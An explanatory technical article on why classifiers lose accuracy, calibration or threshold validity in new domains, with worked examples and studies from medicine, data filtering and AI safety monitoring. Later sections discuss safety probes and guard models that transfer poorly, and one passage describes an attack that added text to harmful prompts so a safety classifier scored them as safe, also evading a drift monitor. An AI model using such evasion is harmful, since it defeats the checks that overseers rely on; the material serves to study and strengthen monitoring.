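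Some of that rise may be deserved, since a rewrite can make a text clearer, though automatic rewriting also introduces errors. But some of the preference for the style seems to come from the training labels. The classifier learned from a language model's ratings. When human annotators rated 100 documents by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages.

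Medical images carry markers of their source that people may not notice. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a network that learned to identify which of four public datasets a chest X-ray came from, and was right almost every time using only the pixels. A disease classifier trained on a mix of those datasets could therefore use the source as a shortcut, though this doesn't prove that a given classifier does.

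**Negatives from another domain.** The marker is most misleading when all the positives come from one source and all the negatives from another. Dadrast and Usefi (2026) deliberately created this split in *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing*. They trained two networks on tumour images from Duke University and tumour-free images from the fastMRI collection, then tested them on a third collection from several hospitals. Recall was above 99%, but accuracy was only 50% and 53%. Those figures imply false positive rates of 99% and 94%, so the networks classified nearly every image as a tumour.

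Dadrast and Usefi then trained the same networks on data in which both classes included images from both sources. Accuracy rose to 85% and 89%, and the implied false positive rates fell to 27% and 22%. The mixed training set was also larger and more varied, which may account for some of the gain. With results at only one threshold, we can't tell how much of the original failure came from an offset and how much from worse ranking within the new collection.

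The same flaw can arise by accident when a benchmark combines several collections. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, examined a popular set of brain scans that merges three collections with different proportions of tumour scans. They fitted a model to file properties such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings, none of which describe anatomy. The model separated tumour from no-tumour scans with a balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.959, about as well as standard image networks did. Those networks receive only resized pixels, so the result is an upper bound on how much the source could reveal to them about the label.

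Developers of text-quality classifiers often deliberately use curated documents as positives and ordinary web pages as negatives. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) point out that the best possible classifier for this task ranks documents by p_HQ(x)/p_LQ(x), or how much more common a document is in the curated set than on the web. Selecting text this way usually improved the language models they trained, but they conclude that the "quality" it measures is closer to similarity of style or domain. A good page in an unusual format could therefore get a low score because the curated set has few pages like it.

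A classifier's scores may cover a narrower range on inputs unlike its training data. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares logits, the raw outputs that a network converts to probabilities. One logit tended to dominate on familiar inputs, while the logits on unfamiliar inputs were closer together, even when the average logit was similar.

How much this harms the ranking between domains depends on the point the scores shrink towards. If a new domain is identical to A except that every score is halved, and so shrinks towards 0, its own AUC is still 0.92. But its positives outscore A's negatives only 81% of the time, while A's positives outscore its negatives 96% of the time. If the scores had instead moved halfway towards 1, the midpoint between A's two classes, both figures would have been 91%, only slightly below the AUC within each domain.

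*CURE-OOD* (2026) gives a case in which the shrinkage moved logits mostly in one direction. It tests models that predict patients' survival from medical scans, where a higher logit means a higher risk of death. Training pushes most logits for the early time intervals well below zero. On scans taken with unfamiliar settings, the logits were on average closer to zero, and therefore higher. Unless those patients really were at greater risk, the scan settings alone raised their predicted risk.

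A classifier trained on data from several domains also learns how strictly each one was labelled. In medicine, researchers commonly label a patient negative if no doctor ordered the test, a practice studied in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022). Suppose certain patients have a 60% chance of a disease at either of two hospitals, but one hospital tests all of them and the other tests half. Then 60% are labelled positive at the first hospital and 30% at the second, so a classifier that can recognise the hospital learns to give the second hospital's patients lower scores.

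Chang and colleagues found unequal testing rates in MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital records. They used theory and simulations to show that positives missed because of unequal testing can create gaps in both within-group and cross-group AUC. However, if two groups have the same mix of patients and the same link between symptoms and disease, no classifier can tell the groups apart, and unequal testing creates no gap.

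### When a cross-domain gap is correct

The gap between 76% and 98% may not be a fault, although the discussion above treats it as one. A borderline input from one domain may be more likely to be positive than a similar input from another, in which case it should rank higher. The marker term in the log-odds would then be accurate, and removing it would make the ranking worse.

Domain C shows that this objection is sound. Its class-conditional score distributions are the same as A's, so with the original scores all four AUCs for A and C are 0.92. But at every score, the odds of a positive are six times as high in C as in A. A classifier that accounted for this would raise every score in C by ln(6)/2 ≈ 0.9, so that equal scores meant equal probabilities of a positive in both domains. After that change, A's positives would score higher than C's negatives only 78% of the time, and C's positives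 would score higher than A's negatives 98% of the time.

This pattern is almost the same as the one between A and B, but here it is an improvement, with pooled AUC rising from 0.92 to 0.94 in an equal mix of A and C. Like any AUC, cross-domain AUC doesn't depend on prevalence, so a low value alone can't show that anything is wrong.

Kallus and Zhou found this problem in their own model, which they fitted to data on COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Higher scores meant a lower risk of reoffending. The AUC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants. But when a Black defendant who didn't reoffend was compared with a white defendant who did, the Black defendant scored higher only 60% of the time. When a white defendant who didn't reoffend was compared with a Black defendant who did, the white defendant scored higher 81% of the time.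 The scores were still well calibrated within each group, so a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both.

Kallus and Zhou regard such a gap as a disadvantage for Black defendants, but they acknowledge that when base rates differ, calling it unfair requires a further judgement about which people should face equal risks of misranking. When they removed the gap by applying a separate increasing transform to one group's scores, both cross-group figures became 0.72, but the pooled AUC fell from 0.743 to 0.730. The gap therefore seems to have contained some real information about who would reoffend.

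To tell a correct gap from an offset, an operator needs labels for inputs with the same score in both domains. At a score of 1.645, 29% of inputs in A are positive but only 5% in B, so B's scores are too high. In the adjusted version of C, 29% are positive at that score, as in A, so C's higher scores are justified. Knowing only that C has more positives would justify raising its scores but wouldn't show by how much, and a rise of 2 points instead of 0.9 would create an offset.

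In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) quantify this comparison with relative calibration error. They fit one calibration curve to a group and another to the whole population, then average the squared difference between the curves over the group's scores. A signed version gives the direction of the error.

A large offset can be found with few labels. With 100 labelled inputs near the threshold from each domain, an operator would expect about 29 positives from A and 5 from B, a far larger difference than chance would explain. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 29% against 24%, with 80% power would take about 1,200 labelled inputs from each domain. Sampling at several scores helps distinguish an offset from other problems. In B the share of positives is lower than in A at every score, as an offset would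 produce. A share that rises too slowly with the score suggests weaker ranking within the domain, and one that rises too steeply suggests compressed scores.

You can check whether the classifier responds to the format, without new labels, by changing the marker and leaving the content alone, as in the Wikipedia experiment. But the format might still predict the label in the target domain, so responding to it isn't necessarily a mistake.

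The labels also have to follow the same standard in both domains. In the two-hospital example, the hospital that tests less records fewer cases, and the classifier gives that hospital's patients lower scores. At equal scores, the share of patients with a recorded case would be the same at both hospitals, so the comparison would find no offset even though one hospital's patients were just as sick as the other's. To find the offset, someone would have to test a random sample of patients at both hospitals, including those whose doctors hadn't ordered a test.

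## Moved thresholds, lost calibration and lost ranking

Ranking errors between domains don't matter to an operator who uses the classifier in one new domain and compares that domain's inputs only with each other. Three other things can still go wrong:

- The threshold moves: the old threshold gives a different FPR or recall from before.
- The classifier loses calibration: a given score no longer corresponds to the same share of positives.
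- The classifier loses some or all of its ranking: positives outscore negatives less often than they did, so the AUC is lower.

Domain C has only lost calibration, domain B also has a moved threshold, and domain D has both problems as well as lost ranking. An operator can correct C by recomputing the probabilities and B by subtracting 1 from every score, but D needs a different classifier.

### What an increasing map can repair

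Most simple corrections amount to putting every score through some function g. Suppose that g is strictly increasing, so that a higher score always stays higher. Then for a random positive's score s⁺ and a random negative's score s⁻,

g(s⁺) > g(s⁻) exactly when s⁺ > s⁻, and g(s⁺) = g(s⁻) exactly when s⁺ = s⁻, so

P(g(s⁺) > g(s⁻)) + ½ P(g(s⁺) = g(s⁻)) = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻).

The left side is the AUC after the map and the right side is the AUC before it.

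By the same argument, any threshold on the new scores flags exactly the inputs that some threshold on the old scores would flag. The map therefore leaves the ROC curve unchanged and only lets the operator pick a different point on it. The operator can bring the FPR back to 5% this way, but the target's ROC curve determines the recall at that point.

An operator can also restore calibration by replacing each score with the share of positives among target inputs with that score. This keeps the ranking as long as the share rises with the score. In D, it would give every input a probability of 10%, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish positives from negatives.

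The proof covers only increasing maps. A decreasing map, which reverses the order of the scores, would turn an AUC of 0.3 into 0.7. But no function of the score can separate a positive from a negative with the same score.

### Telling the failures apart

With a labelled random sample from the target domain, an operator can compare the AUC and calibration curves between the source and the target. The operator can also compare the target results at the old threshold with those at the best threshold for the target. The best threshold depends on the purpose. In the table below, it is the one that gives the highest recall at an FPR of 5%.

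| Domain | AUC | Chance of being positive at 1.645 | FPR and recall at 1.645 | Best threshold | Recall at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 29% | 5%, 64% | 1.645 | 64% |
| A without scores below 0 | 0.87 | 29% | 10%, 65% | 1.96 | 53% |
| B | 0.92 | 5% | 26%, 91% | 2.645 | 64% |
| C | 0.92 | 71% | 5%, 64% | 1.645 | 64% |
| D | 0.50 | 10% | 11%, 11% | 2.27 | 5% |

In B, a new threshold restores both of A's rates exactly. In D, the best threshold catches 5% of the positives while flagging 5% of the negatives, which is no better than flagging inputs at random.

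In the filtered version of A, no threshold restores A's recall either, but only because the filter left cases that are harder to classify. A lower AUC can therefore mean either that the classifier misses useful information in the inputs or that the domain is harder. To tell which, an operator can train a second classifier on labelled target data. If the second classifier does much better, the inputs contain information that the first one misses.

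Comparing several existing classifiers can roughly indicate whether the data or the model is responsible for a loss of accuracy. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) tested target detectors on data from several survey platforms. Results differed between platforms, but the easiest platform was the same for all three network architectures, which suggests differences between the surveys rather than a fault in any one model. Over all platforms together, a threshold tuned on validation data produced at most 20 more false alarms than the best possible threshold at the same recall, under 4% of the total. The tuned threshold transferred less well to individual platforms, so each domain needs its own check.

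AUC can't replace the comparison of thresholds, because it averages recall over all false positive rates and the operator uses only one. Suppose a target's negatives follow a wider normal curve, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and its positives follow N(2.55, 1). Recall at a 5% FPR falls from 64% to 53%, but the AUC is still 0.92 because recall rises at higher false positive rates.

The source and target AUCs must also be calculated in the same way. Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for the second version of the Epic sepsis model when they counted each hospital encounter once. The AUCs were 0.72 to 0.83 when they counted every score separately and tested whether it predicted sepsis at any later time in the stay. Comparing an encounter-level AUC from one hospital with a score-level AUC from another could therefore show a loss of ranking that never happened.

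The comparisons need different amounts of data. With 100 labelled positives and 100 labelled negatives, an AUC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.02. A sample of that size is enough to distinguish A from D, but not an AUC of 0.92 from one of 0.90. At a prevalence of 10%, a random sample must contain about 1,000 inputs to include 100 positives. Checking the FPR at the old threshold needs only negatives, and 100 of them would easily be enough to detect B's rise from 5% to 26%.

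### Safety probes moved between two benchmarks

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made most of these comparisons in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*. They studied safety monitors on vision-language models, which respond to images and text together. Whether a request is safe can depend on the image. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food, but dangerous if the food has spoiled.

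The monitors were linear probes, which score a request by taking a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. Zhang and colleagues fitted probes at four layers of each of two models, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B. They fitted each probe on one of two benchmarks, VSCBench or MSSBench, and applied it to the other, which gave 16 combinations of model, layer and transfer direction.

Each threshold was set at the 95th percentile of the harmless requests' scores in the source benchmark, for a false positive rate of 5% there. When probes were moved from VSCBench to MSSBench, the rate was between 1.7% and 13.6%. From MSSBench to VSCBench, it was between 55% and 79.5%.

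The probe with the 79.5% false positive rate also caught 91% of the unsafe requests, because it flagged most requests, harmless or not. Recall alone would have hidden this problem. One SmolVLM2 probe flagged harmless requests more often than unsafe ones (67% versus 62%).

Zhang and colleagues then reset each threshold to the 95th percentile of the scores for the target's harmless requests. This brought the FPR to between 4.2% and 5.1% in all 16 cases. The method partly guaranteed this result, because they measured the FPR on the same requests they had used to set the threshold, and about 5% of any set of scores lies above its 95th percentile. The rate would vary more on new requests.

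Recall after the reset was between 6.4% and 14.4%, averaged over the four layers for each model and direction. Flagging requests at random would have given 5%. Choosing the best possible threshold using the target's own test labels, which no operator could do in advance, raised recall to between 6.9% and 14.8%, a gain of half a percentage point at most. The threshold had moved a long way, but correcting it could not fix the classifiers' poor ranking of the target's requests.

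Recall was low because the AUCs on the new benchmark ranged from 0.48 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. If the two classes' scores were normally distributed with equal spread, as in domain A, an AUC of 0.60 would give a recall of only 10% at a 5% FPR, and an AUC of 0.80 would give 32%. Putting the request before the image in the model's input raised the AUCs only slightly, to between 0.51 and 0.70.

Probes trained on the target benchmark reached recalls of 34.4% to 88.9%, so the benchmarks were not hopelessly hard. The upper end of that range is too high, because a probe could do well on MSSBench by recognising photographs. MSSBench uses each photograph in several requests, always with the same label. The researchers split the data by request text, so 58.5% of its records shared a photograph with the training data. A lookup by image file size, without any model, recovered the labels perfectly.

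When no photograph appeared in both the training and the test data, the target-trained probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.90 and recalls of 29.9% to 41.3%. Their recall was still between two and more than five times that of the transferred probes, depending on the model and benchmark. This is the fairer comparison, although the FPRs do not match exactly. The target-trained probes had FPRs of 2.2% to 6.7%.

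Having the models read each request again under a written safety policy didn't solve the problem either. Probes fitted to that second reading had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.82 and recalls between 6.5% and 30.8% when tested on the other benchmark.

The cause of the ranking failure is still unclear. A probe may have learned what dangerous pictures look like in one benchmark, while the other may contain different dangers. Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much of the loss came from simple pixel statistics, but withdrew their conclusion after finding that the calculation had mixed two different ranking measures. The benchmarks may also use different cutoffs between safe and unsafe, which could lower the AUC even if a probe responded to the same features in both.

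### Hospitals, guard models and curators

Hospitals had met both problems earlier. Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three outside studies and found an AUC of 0.65, with large differences between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside validations. A lower AUC means the model ranked patients by risk less accurately, which hospitals could not have corrected by choosing a different alert threshold.

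The change of hospital may not explain all of the loss. Wong and colleagues also point to the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor and to the nonclinical outcome labels used in its original evaluation. A model that relies on antibiotic orders can look accurate partly because doctors have already recognised the infection.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, ranked patients better than the first at all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, where the first version's AUCs were 0.65 to 0.84. But the sites still couldn't share a threshold, because the one that gave 60% recall ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged encounters were sepsis.

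A classifier that ranks cases well in a new domain can still score very poorly if its threshold is wrong for that domain. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested guard models, which check a language model's inputs or outputs for harmful content, on cases from 20 areas of regulation. The models had been trained on general safety data. At its own threshold, Qwen3Guard had an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect classifier) of only 0.158. Resetting the threshold with ten labelled pairs of cases raised its F1 to 0.804. Its AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 0.908, so it ranked the cases well even before the reset.

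WildGuard showed the same pattern. Its F1 rose from 0.124 to 0.715, and its AUC was 0.875. Resetting the threshold helped less where the ranking was weaker. F1 rose from 0.094 to 0.656 for the HarmBench classifier (AUC 0.735) and from 0.265 to 0.580 for Llama Guard 3 (AUC 0.749). Both final scores are below the 0.67 that flagging every case would have given if half the cases were violations.

Sadhu and colleagues also built their own probe, and its loss of ranking depended heavily on the target, so one successful transfer is weak evidence that the next will succeed. They fitted the probe to ten datasets and tested it on an eleventh, taking each dataset in turn as the target. The mean AUC was 0.728, compared with 0.849 for probes fitted to the target dataset itself. On a medical dataset, the transferred probe did as well as the one fitted to that dataset (0.917 compared with 0.916), but on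 a legal dataset from the same collection, the AUC fell from 0.777 to 0.549, close to chance. When they withheld all the safety datasets or all the compliance datasets from fitting, the AUC on the withheld datasets was about 0.5.

Improving the ranking doesn't necessarily make a threshold transfer better to new data. *Beyond Agreement* (2026) describes a system that scores possible biomedical terms so that human curators know which to check. On unseen datasets, its AUC was about 0.85, up from 0.79 for the baseline of counting how many models agreed. But thresholds chosen on the source data for 95% precision gave only 90% or 91% precision on the new data, barely above the baseline's 89%.

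*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) found that calibration can also change separately from ranking in language models that judge other models' answers. Good results on familiar data do not show which calibration method will work on data from other sources. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked methods for medical vision-language models on both kinds of data. In 30 such comparisons, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.06, and none was significantly positive.

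### Results that don't reveal the cause

Many papers report a loss in performance without giving an AUC, which makes the cause hard to identify. Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025), in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, applied FineWeb-Edu's English classifier for educational text to 10,000 Portuguese documents. At the usual threshold of 3, its F1 was 0.48, compared with 0.77 for a classifier they had trained on Portuguese.

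The English classifier had a precision of 0.45 and a recall of 0.50, which look like averages over the two classes for a classifier that rejected almost everything. Only about one document in ten in the corpus had a high educational or STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) score. If the classifier rejected every document, the low-scoring class would have a precision of about 0.9 and a recall of 1, while the high-scoring class would have 0 for both. The averages would then be 0.45 and 0.50, with an F1 of 0.47.

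So the threshold had almost certainly moved, but the classifier may still have ranked the documents well. Almeida and colleagues could have tested this by measuring the AUC or lowering the threshold. The comparison also favoured their own classifier, because the test labels came from GPT-4o, as did that classifier's training labels. The English classifier had been trained on ratings from Llama 3.

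Another large drop occurred at PAN 2026, a set of public competitions in text analysis. One task was to decide whether an AI system's written reasoning was safe. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) reports that a classifier based on the language model XLM-RoBERTa had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.834 in validation and 0.448 in the test. The training texts averaged 40 to 56 steps in a single language, while the test texts averaged 5 steps and covered more than 15 languages.

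A classifier that gives every text the same label has a macro F1 of 0.33 if half the texts are unsafe, and almost 0.5 if nearly all of them have that label. A score of 0.448 could therefore come from a classifier that ranks texts well but puts nearly all of them on one side of the threshold, or from one that does not rank them usefully. Three simpler methods also lost between 0.14 and 0.29. The one with the best test result, 0.500, had come second in validation.

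Condrey gives a clearer account of a loss in another task, distinguishing human from AI-written solutions to problems. One feature of the classifier was the presence of the phrase "Final Answer", which appeared in 93.6% of the training data and none of the test data. In a classifier that adds up the contributions of its features, the phrase's absence would shift every test score by the same amount, which moves the threshold. The feature would also no longer help separate the classes, which weakens the ranking.

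The same ambiguity affects WILDS, a 2021 benchmark for how well classifiers perform on new domains. One of its tasks is to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training data. The standard measure for that task is accuracy, which can fall because of a moved threshold, a lost ranking or both.

### Thresholds set with a margin

Old thresholds sometimes keep working. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks medical summaries written by language models. One part shows a clinician important sentences from the source document that the summary seems to have left out. The system was meant to miss, on average, no more than 15% of the true omissions in a document.

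They set thresholds on each of five collections of documents, including hospital records, radiology reports and scientific articles, and tested each collection's thresholds on the other four. The system stayed within the limit in 19 of the 20 transfers. In the exception, where thresholds set on a private collection of discharge summaries were applied to another collection of hospital records, the system missed 15.5%.

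Bedi and colleagues attribute this to the margin in the original thresholds. Their procedure accepts a threshold only if the 15% limit holds with 95% confidence. On their own collections, the thresholds missed only 2.1% to 10.3% of omissions, so the risk could rise a good deal before it reached the limit.

Another part of the system, which flags unsupported statements in the summaries, was closer to its error limit. It should miss such statements in no more than 15% of documents. For the private discharge summaries, it usually missed them in 12.7% of documents, but this rose to 17.5% when the researchers set the threshold on short documents and used it on long ones.

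A threshold can keep missed cases within a set limit and still be a poor choice. Domain B would pass such a test easily because its recall rises, but its FPR rises too. Even in its own domains, the omission checker required clinicians to look at between 26% and 72% of the source sentences. Bedi and colleagues say the transferred thresholds were inefficient and advise recalibrating for each new domain.

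A margin can reduce recall, as the invented domains show. To keep the FPR at or below 5% even if scores rise by 1 point, as they do in B, an operator in A would have to set the threshold at 2.645. A's FPR would then be 0.4%, but its recall would fall from 64% to 26%.

A margin can also be too small. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) set thresholds for software that outlines organs in CT scans, with limits on how much of each organ it could miss. In the source data, the software missed 2.8% on average across the 5% and 10% limits. In the new data, it exceeded the 10% limit for seven of the twelve organs. It met the limit for the two adrenal glands only because their threshold was zero, which marks everything as part of the organ. Only the bladder, liver and stomach met the limit with a useful threshold.

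## Comparing score distributions, and what the comparison cannot show

Measuring a classifier's AUC or FPR on a target domain requires labels, which operators often don't have. They do have the classifier's score for every input, so they can compare the target's score distribution with the source's and investigate if the two differ. This takes little work, but a large difference can be harmless, and a classifier can stop working without any change in its score distribution.

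### Ways to compare two sets of scores

Write F for the CDF of the source scores and G for the CDF of the target scores. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

KS = maxₛ |F(s) − G(s)|.

For A and B, the gap is largest at a score of about 0.5. About 63% of A's inputs score at or below that point, compared with 28% of B's, so the KS distance is about 0.35. The KS distance uses only the order of the scores, so applying the same strictly increasing function to both domains' scores doesn't change it. Increasing B's offset from 1 point to 100 would bring the distance to 1, its maximum, and increasing the offset further to 1,000 points wouldn't change it.

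The Wasserstein distance measures how far the scores have moved. It is the average distance between matching quantiles:

W = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)| du.

Every quantile of B is 1 point above the same quantile of A, so W = 1. Every quantile of C is also above the same quantile of A, but by varying amounts, so W is the difference between the mean scores, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. W is in the units of the score, so changing a scale from 0–1 to 0–100 multiplies it by 100, and no single cutoff can suit all classifiers.

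A quantile-quantile plot shows the gaps that the Wasserstein distance averages. It plots each source quantile on the horizontal axis against the matching target quantile on the vertical axis. If the two distributions are identical, the plot follows the diagonal. B gives a line parallel to the diagonal and 1 point above it, while halving all of A's scores would give a line with half the diagonal's slope. C gives a curve that is above the diagonal by 0.25 at the 10th percentile, 0.6 at the median and almost 1 at the 90th percentile.

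Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the people a credit scorecard is scoring now with those it was built on. The analyst sorts the scores into bins. If bin i holds a share pᵢ of the source scores and qᵢ of the target scores, then

PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).

With ten bins that each hold a tenth of A's scores, the PSI between A and C is 0.25. The top bin contributes 0.17 of this, because it holds 27% of C's scores but 10% of A's. Under the usual interpretation, given in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one.

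The PSI is infinite if a bin is empty in one domain and not in the other. It is a binned version of a quantity called the Jeffreys divergence, and Haas and Sibbald, in *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator*, offer a numerically stable variant. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the problem by comparing each domain with the average of the two, mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2:

JS = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ).

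The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Neither it nor the population stability index (PSI) accounts for the distance between bins, so moving a tenth of the scores into the next bin can count as much as moving them to the far end of the scale.

The last method is to train a second classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. Its AUC on held-out inputs is 0.5 if it can't distinguish the domains and 1 if it separates them perfectly. This domain classifier can use the scores alone or the full inputs, but with full inputs it can pick up differences unrelated to the task. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* trained domain classifiers on the text of questions from eight tasks, including arithmetic, programming and reading comprehension. The median AUC was 1.0, which shows only that the questions differ.

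The table compares each invented domain with A. PSI and JS divergence use the ten bins described above, and the domain classifier is the best possible one that uses only scores.

| Domain | KS | PSI | JS | Wasserstein | Domain classifier's AUC | FPR and recall at 1.645 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A without scores below 0 | 0.45 | Infinite | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 10%, 65% |
| B | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 26%, 91% |
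| C | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 5%, 64% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 11%, 11% |

The filtered version of A is the furthest from A on three of the five measures, although each of its scores still corresponds to the same probability as in A. C is far enough from A to trigger an alarm in a bank, but it has the same FPR and recall as A. D has lost its ranking entirely, but its distance from A is zero on every measure.

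Even a quantile-quantile plot can't show why scores have changed. C's scores are higher than A's because more of its inputs are positive. But some increasing function would also turn A's score distribution into exactly C's. Suppose an unfamiliar format stretches the scores in this way in another domain, which otherwise has the same inputs and the same 10% prevalence as A. This domain and C have identical score distributions, so all the measures above are the same for both. At the threshold of 1.645, however, the FPR is 5% in C and 22% in the stretched domain. An operator who wants an FPR of 5% would need to raise the threshold in the stretched domain but not in C.

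### Changes in the far tail

Few inputs usually score near the threshold, so measures of the whole distribution give those inputs little weight. The security product that blocks at an FPR of 0.1% has a threshold of 3.09 in domain A. Suppose 1% of the negatives in a new domain score 4 because of some shared feature, and nothing else differs from A. The FPR rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, so the product blocks eleven times as many harmless inputs.

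The KS distance between this domain and A is only 0.009, and the PSI is about 0.001, a hundredth of the level at which a bank would start to take notice. The KS distance limits how much the share of inputs above any threshold can change, but that limit of 0.9 percentage points is nine times the 0.1% of negatives that the operator intended to block. The PSI also puts all scores above 1.72 in its top bin, so it doesn't change when a score moves from 2 to 4.

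The Wasserstein distance is more sensitive to scores that move a long way, but here it is still only about 0.04. Raising every score by 0.04 points would give the same distance and barely affect the FPR.

Comparing the share of inputs above the threshold is more direct. In this example, it rises from 1.5% to 2.4%. This difference is statistically significant at the 5% level with about 1,800 scores from each domain, whereas a gap of 0.009 in a KS test becomes significant only with about 46,000 from each. The operator can also look at which domains the inputs above the threshold come from. Without labels, neither check can distinguish a rise in false positives from a rise in true positives.

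### Sample size and mixed traffic

Two samples from the same domain never match perfectly, so a measured distance has to be judged against what chance would produce. For samples of n and m scores, a KS distance is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds roughly

1.36 √(1/n + 1/m).

The limit is 0.19 for two samples of 100, so a test of that size would often miss the difference between A and C. With a million scores in each sample, the limit is 0.002. Raising every score by 0.006 would produce a difference above that limit, although A's FPR would rise only from 5% to 5.06%.

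In *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) compared US cancer registry data from different years. Most chi-squared tests found significant differences in patients' age, sex or type of cancer, even though the effects were small (0.01 to 0.09 on Cramér's V, a scale from 0 to 1). They say their large sample probably caused false positives. A simpler explanation is that the differences were real but too small to matter, which a significance test isn't designed to rule out.

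The PSI's fixed limits of 0.1 and 0.25 have the opposite fault, because they don't change with sample size. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) calls them arbitrary constants. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that analysts use them without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss changes. The critical review notes that a proper limit should fall as the sample grows and rise with the number of bins.

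When nothing has changed, the PSI for samples of size n and m is approximately (1/n + 1/m) times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bins. With ten bins and two samples of 100, the PSI exceeds 0.1 about 83% of the time and 0.25 about 19% of the time. With two samples of 100,000, it exceeds 0.0004 less than 5% of the time, so a PSI of 0.07 would be overwhelming evidence of a change, but under the rule of thumb it still counts as no substantial change. Raising all of A's scores by 0.3 gives a PSI of about 0.07 and raises the FPR at a threshold of 1.645 from 5% to 9%.

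An operator who repeatedly tests a live stream for shift will eventually get a false alarm. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a monitor that computes the KS distance between the latest 100 or 200 scores and a fixed reference sample. Leong ran it on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest distance reached in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of those values. This threshold accounts for repeated testing, at least over streams of the same length.

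The monitor tracked the scores of four safety classifiers as five kinds of harmful prompt entered a stream of harmless ones. In 86.8% of 800 runs, it raised an alarm after the change and none on a matching stream with no change. With a window of 100 scores, detection took about 40 prompts on average. The delay depended on both the classifier and the kind of prompt. Detecting paraphrased harmful prompts took 28 prompts with a classifier based on DeBERTa, a small language model, and 86 with Google's ShieldGemma.

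These streams went from almost all harmless to mostly harmful, a much larger version of the change from A to C. A good classifier should give harmful prompts higher scores, so Leong describes the results as detecting a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

Harmless traffic can also trigger the alarm. Leong set an alarm for the DeBERTa classifier on one source of harmless prompts, then ran it on a mixture of five, including code, creative writing and general conversation. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. The classifier had scored every prompt in the mixture at 0.5 or below, so it flagged none of them, but their scores were distributed differently from those of the original source. Resetting the alarm on the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. This was an exploratory test of one classifier, but setting the alarm on a mixture makes sense generally, since an alarm set on a single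 source goes off in response to ordinary variety.

A more sensitive monitor isn't necessarily better. In Leong's simulations, the KS monitor with a window of 100 raised an alarm in 80% of runs only when about 20% of the traffic had changed. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, reached the same rate with a 4% change, but took about 930 prompts. On the mixed harmless traffic, however, CUSUM raised false alarms in every stream in one run and in only 6.6% of streams in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two results.

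Leong also found a case that resembles domain D. An attack had added text to 22 harmful prompts so that the DeBERTa classifier would score them as safe. Most of them scored about 0.01, like the harmless prompts around them, so the classifier's own monitor had little difference to detect and missed them in 38 of 40 runs. With so few prompts, even a monitor on another classifier, whose scores the attack text had not lowered in the same way, caught them in only 14 of 40 runs.

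### Why unlabelled data can't guarantee calibration

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* proves that, without some assumption about the target's labels, no method can guarantee calibrated probabilities in a target domain using only labelled source data and unlabelled target data. A better distance measure would therefore not solve the problem of D.

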